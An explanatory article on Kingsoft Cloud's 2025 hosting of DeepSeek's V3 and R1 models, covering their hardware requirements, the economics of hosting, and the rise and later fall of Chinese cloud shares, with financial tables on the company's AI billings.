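# Kingsoft Cloud's hosting of DeepSeek models and the 2025 boom in Chinese open models

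## What Kingsoft Cloud did when it hosted DeepSeek's models

Kingsoft Cloud is a Chinese cloud computing company that rents out servers and storage in its data centres and builds computing systems for companies and government bodies. In early 2025 it began offering its customers V3 and R1, two AI models from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek. Anyone can download the models for free, and most of Kingsoft Cloud's rivals began to offer them within days of one another. Shares in Chinese cloud companies, including Kingsoft Cloud's, rose sharply that February because investors expected cheap open models to raise demand for computing. Whether that was a good reason to buy the shares depends first on what a cloud company sells when it hosts another company's model, and on who pays for the machines.

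Kingsoft Cloud was founded in 2012. Its largest shareholder is Kingsoft Corporation, a Beijing software company known for the WPS office programs, and the phone maker Xiaomi also holds shares, according to Kingsoft Cloud's *Form 20-F*, its 2025 annual report to the US securities regulator. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, chairs the board, and the head office is in Xiaomi's science park in Beijing. The company has primary listings on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, according to *Kingsoft Cloud HK$2.8 billion placement of shares* by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised on the share sale. In early 2025, Kingsoft Cloud had no leading AI model of its own. Alibaba had launched a rival to DeepSeek's V3, Qwen 2.5-Max, that January, but then put DeepSeek's models on its cloud too, Verdict reported.

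### The models and their licence

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024). It is a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to turn a prompt into a reply. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It has the same structure and size as V3 but works through a problem in writing before answering.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes how this came about. DeepSeek's researchers began with V3-Base, the version of V3 not tuned for conversation. They had it produce 16 answers to each of a large number of mathematics and programming questions, without giving it worked solutions. They used a program to check the final answers, then adjusted the model's weights to favour answers that scored above their group's average. During this training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an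 American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the replies grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. (A token is a short word or part of one, and companies measure and charge for model use in tokens.) This first version mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so the researchers added rounds of training on written examples to make R1 itself.

V3 and R1 need the same machines to run, but R1 keeps them busy for longer on each question. On its own service, DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens of output from V3 and $2.19 from R1.

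V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download the finished weights and run them. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. The announcement included the line "Distill & commercialize freely!" V3 had come out under DeepSeek's own licence, which also allowed commercial use. A cloud company could therefore load the files onto its own chips and charge for the answers without signing a contract with DeepSeek or paying it royalties. Such a service doesn't use DeepSeek's servers, so customers' prompts never reach them. A cloud company can't do the same with a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT series, because only OpenAI and the partners it chooses have the weights.

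DeepSeek released six smaller, distilled models along with R1. Its researchers made them by further training existing open models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on text that R1 had generated. The six range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek rated the two largest as comparable to o1-mini, then OpenAI's small reasoning model. All six carry R1's name, so an announcement of "support for DeepSeek-R1" in February 2025 could refer to the full model or to one a hundredth of its size.

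### How much hardware R1 needs

A model's weights have to be in fast memory before a chip can compute with them. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 with nearly all weights stored in eight bits, or one byte, so 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes (GB). The programmer Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, measured V3's download at a slightly larger 687.9 GB and counted 685 billion parameters. The extra 14 billion belong to an add-on module that predicts tokens further ahead. DeepSeek suggests using it to speed up replies, but the model runs without it.

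AI servers usually hold eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the calculation. Eight GPUs with 96 GB of memory each provide 768 GB, which fits R1's weights and leaves 97 GB free. The free memory mostly holds intermediate results for each conversation in progress, so the server does not have to recompute them at every token. Eight GPUs with 80 GB each provide 640 GB, which is too little for R1.

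The cloud companies' instructions differ on whether V3 and R1 fit on one server because servers differ in how much memory they have. Google Cloud's *使用多主机 GPU 部署进行 DeepSeek-V3 模型部署*, a guide to running V3 across several servers, lists both models among those too big for the memory of a single one. Alibaba Cloud's *Deploy full-featured DeepSeek on one GPU* runs them on one rented server with eight 96 GB chips, or 768 GB in total. The "one GPU" in the title must mean one GPU server, since no single chip of the time had close to 671 GB of memory. The sample code for R1 in DeepSeek's paper uses two servers' worth of H800s, sixteen in all. The H800 is an 80 GB chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

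| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Weights at one byte each | Weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 or R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 671 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Distilled R1, 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 70 GB | 140 GB |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 7 GB | 14 GB |

DeepSeek published the distilled models at two bytes per parameter. At that precision, the 7-billion-parameter model fits on one modest chip, the 32-billion model fits on one large chip, and the 70-billion model needs two large chips unless it is compressed.

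The column of parameters used per token reflects a design called mixture of experts. Most of V3's parameters are in blocks called experts. In each layer that has them, a component called the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining models of this type, reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, about one eighteenth of the model. Each parameter used requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 74 billion operations, compared with about 1,340 billion if the model used every parameter.

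None of this saves memory, because the router chooses experts separately for each token in every layer. Experts that were not used for one token may be needed for the next, and fetching them from disk each time would take far longer than the calculation. A busy server also handles many conversations at once, which together use nearly all the experts at any moment. The distilled model with 70 billion parameters fits in about a fifth of the memory, even at two bytes per parameter, but it uses every parameter for each token and so does almost twice as much arithmetic per token as the full R1.

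A host of R1 therefore has a large fixed cost and a small cost for each additional token. One customer asking one question at a time ties up a whole server and leaves most of its computing power unused, so a host saves money by serving as many customers as possible from the same copy of the model. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how LMSYS, the group behind the free serving software SGLang, spread the model over 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. Dividing the experts among so many chips left each one with fewer weights to hold and room for more conversations, and separate servers processed the prompts and generated the replies. The team measured 52,300 tokens of input and 22,300 tokens of output per second per server, close to the figures DeepSeek had published for its own system, and released all the code in May 2025. SGLang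 had only just gained these features, so a cloud company that launched R1 in February with off-the-shelf software could run the same model but probably paid more for each token.

### Three products, and what Kingsoft Cloud offered

"Hosting" covers three products, and the money moves differently in each.

In a model API service, the customer's software sends a prompt to the cloud company over the internet and gets a reply. The customer pays by the token. At DeepSeek's launch prices for R1, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 3,000 cost about 0.7 US cents. The cloud company pays for the engineers who keep the service running and for the chips, even when nobody is using them. The attraction for the customer, according to Google Cloud's *DeepSeek models*, is that there is no infrastructure to manage.

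A customer who rents servers to run the model pays by the hour or the month instead. The bill doesn't depend on how many tokens the model processes, so the customer bears the risk of idle chips. The cloud company earns only its usual rent for the servers, and the model gives customers a reason to rent them.

A private installation runs the model on machines reserved for one organisation, commonly inside its own network. The customer buys or leases the hardware and pays a supplier to install and maintain the software. For an organisation with few users, this is the most expensive way to run R1. Organisations usually choose it so that no data leaves their premises.

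Kingsoft Cloud's first reported offers were mostly rented servers. On 10 February 2025 it announced wider support for R1 and V3, for both generating answers and further training, on its public cloud and on the clouds it runs for government bodies and state-owned companies. Because this was an expansion, some form of support must have existed earlier. GuruFocus' *Kingsoft Cloud (KC) Hits Record Highs on DeepSeek Support Expansion* (2025), an item for investors, reports that customers could use free ready-made images of the distilled models on GPU servers, which they still paid to rent. An image is a copy of a disk with the software already installed, and it saves an engineer perhaps a day of work. On 13 February the company added a distilled R1 to KDX, its data platform.

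Kingsoft Cloud's *在KCE集群部署DeepSeek-R1大模型(以vLLM为例)* (2025), last updated on 17 February, explains how to run "the DeepSeek-R1 large model" on the company's container service, which starts and supervises programs across a group of rented machines. Its example uses the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. The customer puts the weights on a storage volume, attaches it, and starts an image from Kingsoft Cloud's library that contains vLLM, a free program for serving language models. This gives the customer a chat page for people who do not program and a private service that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so software written for OpenAI's models needs little change. Everything except the machines and storage was free, and a competent customer could have built the same service on any other cloud.

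The Government Service and Data Management Bureau of Zhuhai, a coastal city in Guangdong, launched the full 671-billion-parameter R1 with Kingsoft Cloud and the local branch of the state operator China Telecom. The model ran on the bureau's e-government extranet, a network for official business, and was meant for government paperwork and the public hotline. SMM's *Zhuhai Launches DeepSeek Large Model for Government Affairs and Hotline Services* (19 February 2025) does not give the price, the number of chips or the division of work between the two suppliers. Based on the model's memory requirements, Zhuhai needed at least one server with eight 96 GB chips, or two with smaller chips, unless the suppliers compressed the model. For a supplier, that is a modest hardware sale, plus whatever it can charge for installation and upkeep.

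Other local governments were also adopting R1 that month. Shenzhen had opened it to all its agencies on 16 February, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025), which does not mention Kingsoft Cloud. In Ordos, in Inner Mongolia, the municipal data bureau ran R1 wholly inside the government network, where staff used it to search records and correct documents, according to China Daily's *Ordos data bureau deploys DeepSeek-R1 model* (2025). China Telecom, Kingsoft Cloud's partner in Zhuhai, sold a similar service without it in nearby Dongguan, where China Telecom's cloud arm installed the full model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The installation was private to protect sensitive government data, according to Tianyi Cloud's *按下政务服务“加速键”,天翼云×DeepSeek赋能东莞智慧政务建设* (2025).

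### The other clouds

Kingsoft Cloud was not early to host DeepSeek's models. Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* dates the main launches to the first three days of February, during the Lunar New Year holiday. Huawei's cloud was first, on 1 February, with an API service for V3 and R1 built with the start-up SiliconFlow on Huawei's own chips. The next day, Tencent released a version of R1 that a developer could start on a rented machine in three minutes. On 3 February, Alibaba added both models to its gallery for one-click installation, and Baidu offered them on its Qianfan platform at very low prices. DigiTimes reported that Baidu would charge nothing until 18 February.

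Smaller suppliers moved just as fast. ZStack, which sells software for companies' private clouds, announced on 2 February that customers could install V3 and R1 on their own premises, on Chinese or foreign chips. By 17 February, Amazon, Microsoft and all three of China's state telecom operators were also running R1, according to S&P Global China Ratings' *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* (2025).

Competitors could match everything in Kingsoft Cloud's offer, because the weights and much of the software were the same everywhere. A cloud company could still compete on price, reliability, available chips and its standing with particular customers, but it could already do that before DeepSeek. Baidu's two-week free offer also shows that API prices tend to fall when every seller has the same model.

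### From one model family to nearly forty

DeepSeek's releases were the start of a long run of open models from China. DeepSeek released an improved V3 in March 2025, followed by V3.1 and V3.2. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April. In July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, these don't fit in the memory of a server with eight 96 GB chips. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December, with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active for each token. Like V3, the largest of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so the same method works for estimating the hardware needed to host them. MiMo-V2-Flash would need about half of an eight-chip server.

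A host can add such a model quickly. Stock News' *Kingsoft Cloud (KC.US) Launches Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash Model on StarFlow Platform* (2025) reports that Kingsoft Cloud had the model on StarFlow (Xingliu in Chinese), its platform for training and running models, by 17 December. On the *KC Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), managers had already mentioned an open-source model marketplace. By 21 January 2026, StarFlow supported nearly 40 models, including DeepSeek's, Qwen3, Kimi and MiMo, according to Deep News' *Kingsoft Cloud's Xingliu Platform Undergoes Comprehensive Upgrade*.

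By then the company was also selling a model API service. Its instructions for programmers explain how to connect Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to Kingsoft Cloud's servers so that it uses DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Anthropic's own model. Programmers can switch to Qwen3, Kimi K2 or GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu, by changing one line. This is convenient for customers, and it means that no single model keeps them on the platform. They can move to another cloud by changing little more than the server address and API key.

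A customer with enough chips also doesn't need a cloud company. According to its *本地大模型API使用文档*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University runs DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and a small Qwen model for its staff and students, who can apply for API keys. At one byte per parameter, the four models' weights total about 1,700 GB, which would fit in the memory of three servers with eight 96 GB chips each.

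## Why Chinese cloud shares rose in February 2025

When the Hong Kong stock exchange reopened after the Lunar New Year on 3 February 2025, Kingsoft Cloud's shares rose by 31.43%, according to GuruFocus' *Kingsoft Cloud (KC) Surges Over 19% Amid Strategic Developments* (2025). They rose by more than 9% the next day, which brought the gain over five trading days to about 70%, according to GuruFocus' *Kingsoft Cloud (KC) Surges Amidst AI Developments* (2025). On 10 February they gained another 9% and set a record, GuruFocus reported. On 14 February they rose by about 19% during trading, to HK$10.62.

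The record applies only to the Hong Kong shares, which began trading in December 2022. The company's US shares have traded on Nasdaq since May 2020, and they cost several times as much in early 2021 as in February 2025.

Other Chinese technology shares also rose, though more slowly. Between 13 January and 12 February, Alibaba gained 46% and the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology companies listed in Hong Kong, gained 25%, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba shares surge to highest since 2022 on AI rally* (2025). Kingsoft Cloud gained more than the index's 25% on 3 February alone. By 21 February, the index was up 34% for the year and Alibaba more than 70% (Gordon, *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype*, 2025). The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the US exchange, was up 5.2%.

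### The argument for buying cloud shares

The argument had four premises. Cheap open models would raise the total use of AI. Customers would pay cloud companies to run the models. A cloud company without a leading model of its own would gain, because it could now host a rival's model without paying for it. And competition would not eliminate the profit.

Minsheng Securities, a Chinese brokerage, argued for most of this in *为什么 DeepSeek 最受益方向是云产业链* (2025), a research note dated 9 February on why cloud companies stood to benefit most from DeepSeek. Among public cloud companies, it picked Kingsoft Cloud and its smaller competitor UCloud. The Hong Kong brokerage CLSA raised its target price for Kingsoft Cloud's US shares from $5.50 to $20.50. Each US share represents 15 Hong Kong shares, so the new target equals about HK$10.60 per Hong Kong share, almost exactly the price on 14 February.

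Minsheng pointed to DeepSeek's own app, which had 22 million daily users three weeks after its release, as evidence that use would grow. It also quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who expected people to consume more and write more apps as the price of tokens fell. This is the Jevons paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The paradox holds only if use grows by a larger factor than the cost falls. Minsheng put the cost of running DeepSeek's model at about one fiftieth of OpenAI's. If prices fell as far as costs, a customer who switched from OpenAI would need more than fifty times as many tokens before its bill went up. Customers who had never paid for AI would add to demand from their first token, and China had many more of them because OpenAI didn't offer its services there.

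Investors in New York had drawn the opposite conclusion in late January, when they sold chip shares for fear that efficient models would need fewer chips. It was also unclear whether Chinese users would pay. Bloomberg called slow adoption and unwillingness to pay, among both businesses and consumers, a key hurdle for the country's AI companies, and quoted JPMorgan analysts on investors' concerns about making money from AI. At the time, analysts estimated that Alibaba's cloud revenue had grown by 9.7% in the last quarter of 2024 and Baidu's by 7.7%, compared with 31% at Microsoft. A week later, Gordon reported that the actual figures for Alibaba and Baidu were higher, at 13% and 26% respectively. But that quarter ended before R1 came out, so the figures are little evidence of DeepSeek's effect.

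DeepSeek was short of machines, and its service broke down repeatedly in late January as users arrived, so Minsheng expected cloud companies to serve the customers that DeepSeek could not. S&P Global China Ratings forecast that data centres would fill up, and that those renting space to many small customers would benefit as more industries adopted AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that developers who built on the company's open Qwen models would naturally run their applications on Alibaba Cloud, Gordon reported.

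Yet open weights also make it easier to do without a cloud company. S&P's analysts expected models to run directly on phones and personal computers, with faster replies and better privacy. Lenovo, a computer maker, hoped for the same from small distilled models, and its shares rose by 15.5% on 21 February. Investors were therefore buying both the companies that would rent out computing and a company that would help customers avoid renting it. Cloud companies earn nothing when a model runs on a customer's laptop, but both kinds of company could do well if total use grew enough.

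The hardware table in Minsheng's note wrongly lists R1 as a model with 15 billion parameters that needs about 30 GB of memory and can run on a single gaming graphics card. The full R1 is about 45 times that size. Based on this error, the note concluded that companies with large stocks of such cards might gain most, and singled out Shunwang Technology, which had them in more than 300 small data centres. Those cards could run only the smaller distilled models. Correcting the error weakens the case for Shunwang and strengthens the case for Kingsoft Cloud, since few customers own a server big enough for the full model.

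Kingsoft Cloud's lack of a leading model mattered less once everyone could host DeepSeek's. Minsheng's analysts argued that cloud companies would now start from the same position, and that the size of their chip pools and customer bases would decide who won. By that standard, though, the largest companies should win. Alibaba's cloud business took in $4.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024. Kingsoft Cloud's entire revenue in the quarter before was one sixteenth of that, $269 million, according to Luckbox's *Move Over DeepSeek, Kingsoft Cloud Has Rallied More Than 500%*.

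Share prices were mixed evidence that DeepSeek had removed the advantage of owning a model. Baidu had launched a chatbot early and now faced a free competitor, and its shares had gained only 11% by 21 February, which is consistent with that idea. But Alibaba's shares had risen more than 70%, even though it owned one of the best models in China.

The premise about profit had the least support. Minsheng mentioned fiercer competition in its list of risks, but its own table showed eleven Chinese cloud companies adding DeepSeek's models within eight days. To show that the business could be lucrative, its analysts cited Hikvision's gross margin of 44% (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells). But Hikvision makes surveillance cameras and rents computing from Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, so its margin is evidence that a cloud company's customer can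 make money, not that a cloud company can.

There were also reasons to doubt that more demand would bring cloud and data-centre companies more profit. S&P Global China Ratings warned that data centres take a long time to pay back their cost, so new investment could increase debt. Most of the data-centre companies it had assessed already had high debts. According to Luckbox, Kingsoft Cloud had lost $151 million in the third quarter of 2024, equal to more than half its revenue.

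### How much of the rise came from hosting DeepSeek

Kingsoft Cloud's announcement came too late to explain most of the rise. Minsheng dated it to Saturday 8 February, so investors could not trade on it until Monday 10 February. By Friday 7 February, Kingsoft Cloud's shares had already gained about 40% in five days. Nearly all of that gain came on Monday 3 and Tuesday 4 February, when rises of 31% and 9% compounded to 43%. The announcement could have caused the 9% rise on 10 February and perhaps some of the later movement. Investors may have guessed a week earlier that the company would host models its rivals were already hosting, but in that case they were buying because of DeepSeek's fame rather than anything Kingsoft Cloud had done.

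Chinese media reports were also circulating on 3 February that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, who chairs Kingsoft Cloud, had hired Luo Fuli, a developer of DeepSeek's earlier V2 model, to help lead Xiaomi's work on large models. GuruFocus attributed that day's jump to both the reported hire and the success of DeepSeek's app. iTiger's *Kingsoft Cloud (KC) Surges 20% on AI Talent Move* attributed the rise in the US shares to the hire. If Xiaomi trained bigger models, it would need more computing power, which Kingsoft Cloud had an agreement to supply. This would be a reason to buy the shares even if no outside customer ever used DeepSeek on Kingsoft Cloud's servers.

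Comparison with UCloud, which had no such tie to Xiaomi, helps to roughly separate the two causes. UCloud's shares rose by about 70% in the three trading days from 5 February, when the mainland exchanges reopened, according to Minsheng. That is close to the maximum possible under its exchange's 20% daily limit. Enthusiasm for DeepSeek was evidently enough to raise a small cloud company's shares steeply without a link to Xiaomi. Xiaomi may still have contributed to Kingsoft Cloud's rise, and news items that name a cause on the day of a jump are weak evidence either way.

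Two other events lifted Chinese technology shares in general. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 9.2% on 13 February after the news outlet Yicai reported that the company had confirmed it was working with Apple on AI features for China. On 17 February Xi Jinping met leading technology executives, which investors took as a sign of government support for private companies. Kingsoft Cloud's shares had reached HK$10.62 three days before the meeting, so it can have contributed to that rise only if investors expected it.

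The rise had also begun long before R1. Luckbox reported that Kingsoft Cloud's US shares, near $17 in February 2025, had gained more than 500% in a year and more than 60% since the start of January. These gains imply a price of a little under $3 in early 2024 and about $10.50 at the end of that year, so the shares had more than tripled before DeepSeek released R1. In early December, the Swiss bank UBS had advised clients to buy and raised its target from $4.20 to $12.50, after results showed AI revenue up almost 600%. The Japanese bank Nomura also moved to "buy", with a target near $7. Investors already saw Kingsoft Cloud as an AI investment when DeepSeek's fame raised its share price by about half.

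### Selling shares at the higher price

The higher share price let Kingsoft Cloud raise money for chips by issuing fewer new shares. On 16 April 2025 it agreed to sell new shares in the United States and Hong Kong for about $240 million. Its largest shareholder, Kingsoft Corporation, bought more, which brought the total to about $292 million, according to Davis Polk's *Kingsoft Cloud $292 million follow-on offering and concurrent private placement*. The number of shares sold implies a price of about $11.30 per US share, or HK$5.80 per Hong Kong share. That was some 45% below the price on 14 February but still about four times the price of early 2024. Raising the same sum at the early 2024 price would have increased the number of shares by about 40%, instead of 10%.

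By September the shares had recovered, and on the 23rd Kingsoft Cloud agreed to sell 338 million more at HK$8.29 each, 8.8% below that day's close of HK$9.09, according to its *Placing of New Shares Under General Mandate* (2025). The sale raised HK$2.8 billion, or about $360 million, and the company set aside 80% of the proceeds for its AI business. The shares fell as much as 11.3% on 24 September but closed only 2% lower, at HK$8.91, according to Yicai's *Lei Jun-Backed Kingsoft Cloud Drops After Disclosing Discounted Share Sale Plan*.

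The two share sales raised about $650 million. In the first half of 2025, Kingsoft Cloud invested about 4.98 billion yuan (some $690 million) in equipment and other assets, including those it leased or bought with other companies' money. At that pace, the sales covered roughly six months of investment, and the rest would have to come from customers and lenders.

### The fall to HK$3.14

| Date | Price per Hong Kong share | Occasion |
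|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | HK$10.62 | During trading, after the DeepSeek announcements |
| 16 April 2025 | about HK$5.80 | Price of new shares |
| 23 September 2025 | HK$9.09 | Close before the second share sale |
| End of 2025 | HK$5.51 | Year-end close |
| 9 February 2026 | HK$6.86 | During trading, after cloud companies raised prices |
| 20 August 2026 | HK$6.08 | During trading, after half-year results |
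| 23 October 2026 | about HK$4.40 | Converted from $8.52 per US share |
| 24 November 2026 | HK$3.14 | Close before third-quarter results |

The last price is about 70% below the price on 14 February 2025 and 43% below the price at the end of 2025, which 凤凰网's *金山云收入创5年最快增速，九个月负债多了142亿元，利息把利润吃掉了* (2026) gives as HK$5.51. It is also about half the price at the start of 2025, so even investors who bought before R1 came out had lost money if they still held their shares.

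The fall was uneven. The shares were rising again in February 2026, as Google and Amazon raised their cloud prices and the brokerage Huachuang Securities predicted better returns on computing equipment, according to Stock News' *Kingsoft Cloud Shares Surge Over 5%*. 信報財經新聞's *異動股丨金山雲曾飆逾一成 中期虧損收窄* reported that they were still at HK$6.08 on 20 August. That day the US investment bank Jefferies raised its target for the US shares from $17 to $17.70, or about HK$9.20 per Hong Kong share, according to 金融界's *大行评级丨杰富瑞：上调金山云目标价至17.7美元，上调2026及27年收入预测* (2026). The price almost halved over the next three months.

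The wider market is part of the explanation. The brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan said that Hong Kong's technology shares suffered from both falling earnings and falling valuations in 2026 (中金在线, *华泰证券：港股短期密集压力或已接近峰值 金山云的业绩拐点正被看见*, 2026). In mid-November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Even Alibaba warned that this could affect its expansion abroad (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Nvidia also suspended some shipments to China, and Chinese technology shares fell heavily that week (The News International, *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn*, 2026). Kingsoft Cloud's US shares dropped from $6.87 to about $6.40 on 17 November (Wilder, *Kingsoft Cloud (NASDAQ:KC) Shares Gap Down*, 2026). But they had already lost almost a fifth of their value since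 23 October, so the new rules can't explain the whole autumn decline.

Investors still had some confidence in Chinese AI. Goldman Sachs estimated in October that rising prices and new listings had added nearly $5 trillion to the market value of China's AI-related companies since DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to 智通财经网's *美股异动* (2026). Kingsoft Cloud had missed out on that gain, which suggests that some of its problems were specific to the company.

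*业绩与股价的反差 在金山云这份三季报能找到答案吗？* (2026), a 中金在线 article friendly to the company, gives a plausible reason. Investors had stopped rewarding companies for buying chips and wanted to know when the chips would produce profit and cash. Kingsoft Cloud was vulnerable to this change because it had bought so many chips, partly with borrowed money. Its shares traded at 3.9 times revenue in February 2025, by Luckbox's figures, but at only about one times expected annual revenue by November. The later ratio uses forecast revenue, so the two are not quite comparable, but they show that investors were paying much less for each yuan of sales.

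The third-quarter results came out after the Hong Kong market closed on 24 November, so they did not cause the fall to HK$3.14. 凤凰网 reported that revenue rose 40% but interest costs were more than four times operating profit. The shares recovered slightly to HK$3.26 the next morning, according to 新浪财经's *金山云绩后涨超6% 三季度AI云账单收入16.8亿元同比大增115%* (2026). All 16 brokers in a survey cited by 中金在线 still recommended the shares. Their average target price was HK$10, a little below CLSA's February 2025 target, and the lowest was HK$8, more than twice the market price.

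## Whether DeepSeek brought Kingsoft Cloud new business

Kingsoft Cloud's AI business was growing fast before DeepSeek released R1. In the fourth quarter of 2024 the company billed customers 474 million yuan (about $65 million) for AI computing, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, according to its *Unaudited Financial Results* (2025). It was the sixth straight quarter in which this amount, which the company calls AI gross billings, had at least doubled from a year earlier. AI gross billings differ slightly from the revenue in the accounts. They equalled 34% of revenue from the public cloud, the company's rental business. The company reports the systems it builds for individual customers separately, as enterprise cloud.

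Some of the growth came from Kingsoft Cloud's shareholders. Xiaomi, Kingsoft Corporation and their affiliates supplied 22% of total revenue that quarter, and Xiaomi and Kingsoft spent 76% more than a year earlier. In December 2024 shareholders approved up to 11.3 billion yuan of business with them for 2025 to 2027, about ten times what they had spent in 2023. Xiaomi and Kingsoft don't have to spend that much, but the limit shows that even before R1 came out, both expected to need far more computing.

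Kingsoft Cloud had also bought many of the machines by then. In March 2025 its finance chief, Henry He, said the company had spent 5 to 6 billion yuan on servers and network equipment over the previous four quarters. Fast growth in 2025 was therefore likely even without DeepSeek, so growth alone is poor evidence that DeepSeek caused it.

### The March 2025 earnings call

Kingsoft Cloud's managers discussed DeepSeek with analysts on 19 March 2025, two months after R1's release. The chief executive, Zou Tao, spoke in Chinese, so MarketBeat's *Kingsoft Cloud Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* gives an interpreter's English version of his remarks. Zou welcomed R1, saying that it had cut the cost of using a model and would lead more companies and individuals to use one. He also acknowledged that the excitement had raised Kingsoft Cloud's share price.

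An analyst from GF Securities then asked how much inference would contribute. (Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, while training builds the model.) Zou said that many more customers from outside the ecosystem were keen to adopt AI, but none yet needed a cluster, or group of linked machines, of 128, 256 or 512 units for inference. He said the trend was clear but might take some time to show in the financial statements. He expected very strong demand inside the ecosystem, because Xiaomi's phones, home devices and cars would all use large models, as would Kingsoft's WPS office software.

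Zou did not define a unit. Even if he meant single chips, 128 of them would fill 16 servers. At the speed LMSYS measured on its H100 servers, 16 servers could generate about 30 billion tokens a day, enough for ten million replies of 3,000 tokens each. A city government or a mid-sized company trying out R1 needs a tiny fraction of that. Many small customers together can need as much capacity as one large customer, but they take longer to win and serve.

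### What the billings show

| Quarter | Total revenue (million yuan) | AI gross billings (million yuan) | AI billings relative to public cloud revenue | Ecosystem's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 2,232 | 474 | 34% | 22% |
| Q1 2025 | 1,970 | 525 | 39% | 25% |
| Q2 2025 | 2,349 | 729 | 45% | 27% |
| Q3 2025 | 2,478 | about 783 | 45% | 28% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,761 | 926 | 49% | 29% |
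| Q1 2026 | about 2,700 | – | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | about 3,070 | about 1,330 | 56% | – |
| Q3 2026 | 3,478 | 1,683 | 61% | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The AI billings for the second quarter of 2025 come from Kingsoft Cloud (2025). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Pulse 2.0's *Kingsoft Cloud*, and those for the third quarter of that year come from 凤凰网. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 115% growth the company reported a year later.

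Chinese companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models in the first quarter of 2025, but the quarter was weak for Kingsoft Cloud. AI billings rose 11% from the previous quarter, after rising 31% in the quarter before that, and total public cloud revenue fell 4%. Enterprise cloud revenue, which would normally include a private installation such as Zhuhai's, rose only 5% from a year earlier.

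Zou gave an explanation for each line of business, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Ltd (KC) 2025 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Enterprise customers were still setting their budgets around the Lunar New Year. On the public cloud, large customers bring in revenue only once their clusters are running, and Kingsoft Cloud had delivered a 512-node cluster at the end of March. AI billings then rose by 204 million yuan in the second quarter, the largest quarterly increase of the year. The increase is at least as consistent with the delivery of a large cluster as with an influx of new DeepSeek users.

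AI billings almost doubled between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, rising by 452 million yuan. They had risen by roughly 395 million in the year before R1, so the yearly increase was only slightly larger once DeepSeek's models were available. The larger acceleration came in 2026, when third-quarter billings were 900 million yuan higher than a year earlier.

Most of Kingsoft Cloud's revenue growth in 2025 came from Xiaomi, Kingsoft and their affiliates. They spent 804 million yuan in the fourth quarter, up from 493 million a year before, according to *KC Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, a transcript from March 2026. That increase accounts for 59% of the growth in total revenue. Revenue from everyone else grew by about 13%. Among those other customers, the five largest spent 44% more, so spending by the rest must have grown by much less than 13%, if at all. If DeepSeek had brought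 in a broad set of new customers, spending by smaller customers should have risen faster than that.

Sales of private systems don't show a DeepSeek boom either. Enterprise cloud revenue rose 5.3% in 2025, according to Kingsoft Cloud's *Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). The company's fulfilment costs, which include the hardware it supplies with these systems, fell by 69% to 74 million yuan, mainly because it supplied less hardware. In May 2025, Kingsoft Cloud and Kingsoft's office software business were promoting an AI machine for government offices, with the software already installed. The machine may have sold well, but not well enough to stop the overall fall in hardware supplied. In the third quarter of 2026, enterprise cloud revenue was 0.6% lower than a year before.

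DeepSeek could still have helped indirectly by persuading Xiaomi to spend more. Zou said in May 2025 that Xiaomi's demand had much to do with the AI business's growth, and that Xiaomi had trained its own 7-billion-parameter model on Kingsoft Cloud's machines. The timing suggests that DeepSeek was not the original reason for this demand, since by Zou's later account the ecosystem's leaders had decided in August 2024 that Xiaomi would develop large models and Kingsoft Cloud would not. R1 may have made Xiaomi more ambitious after that, but how much can't be determined from the billings.

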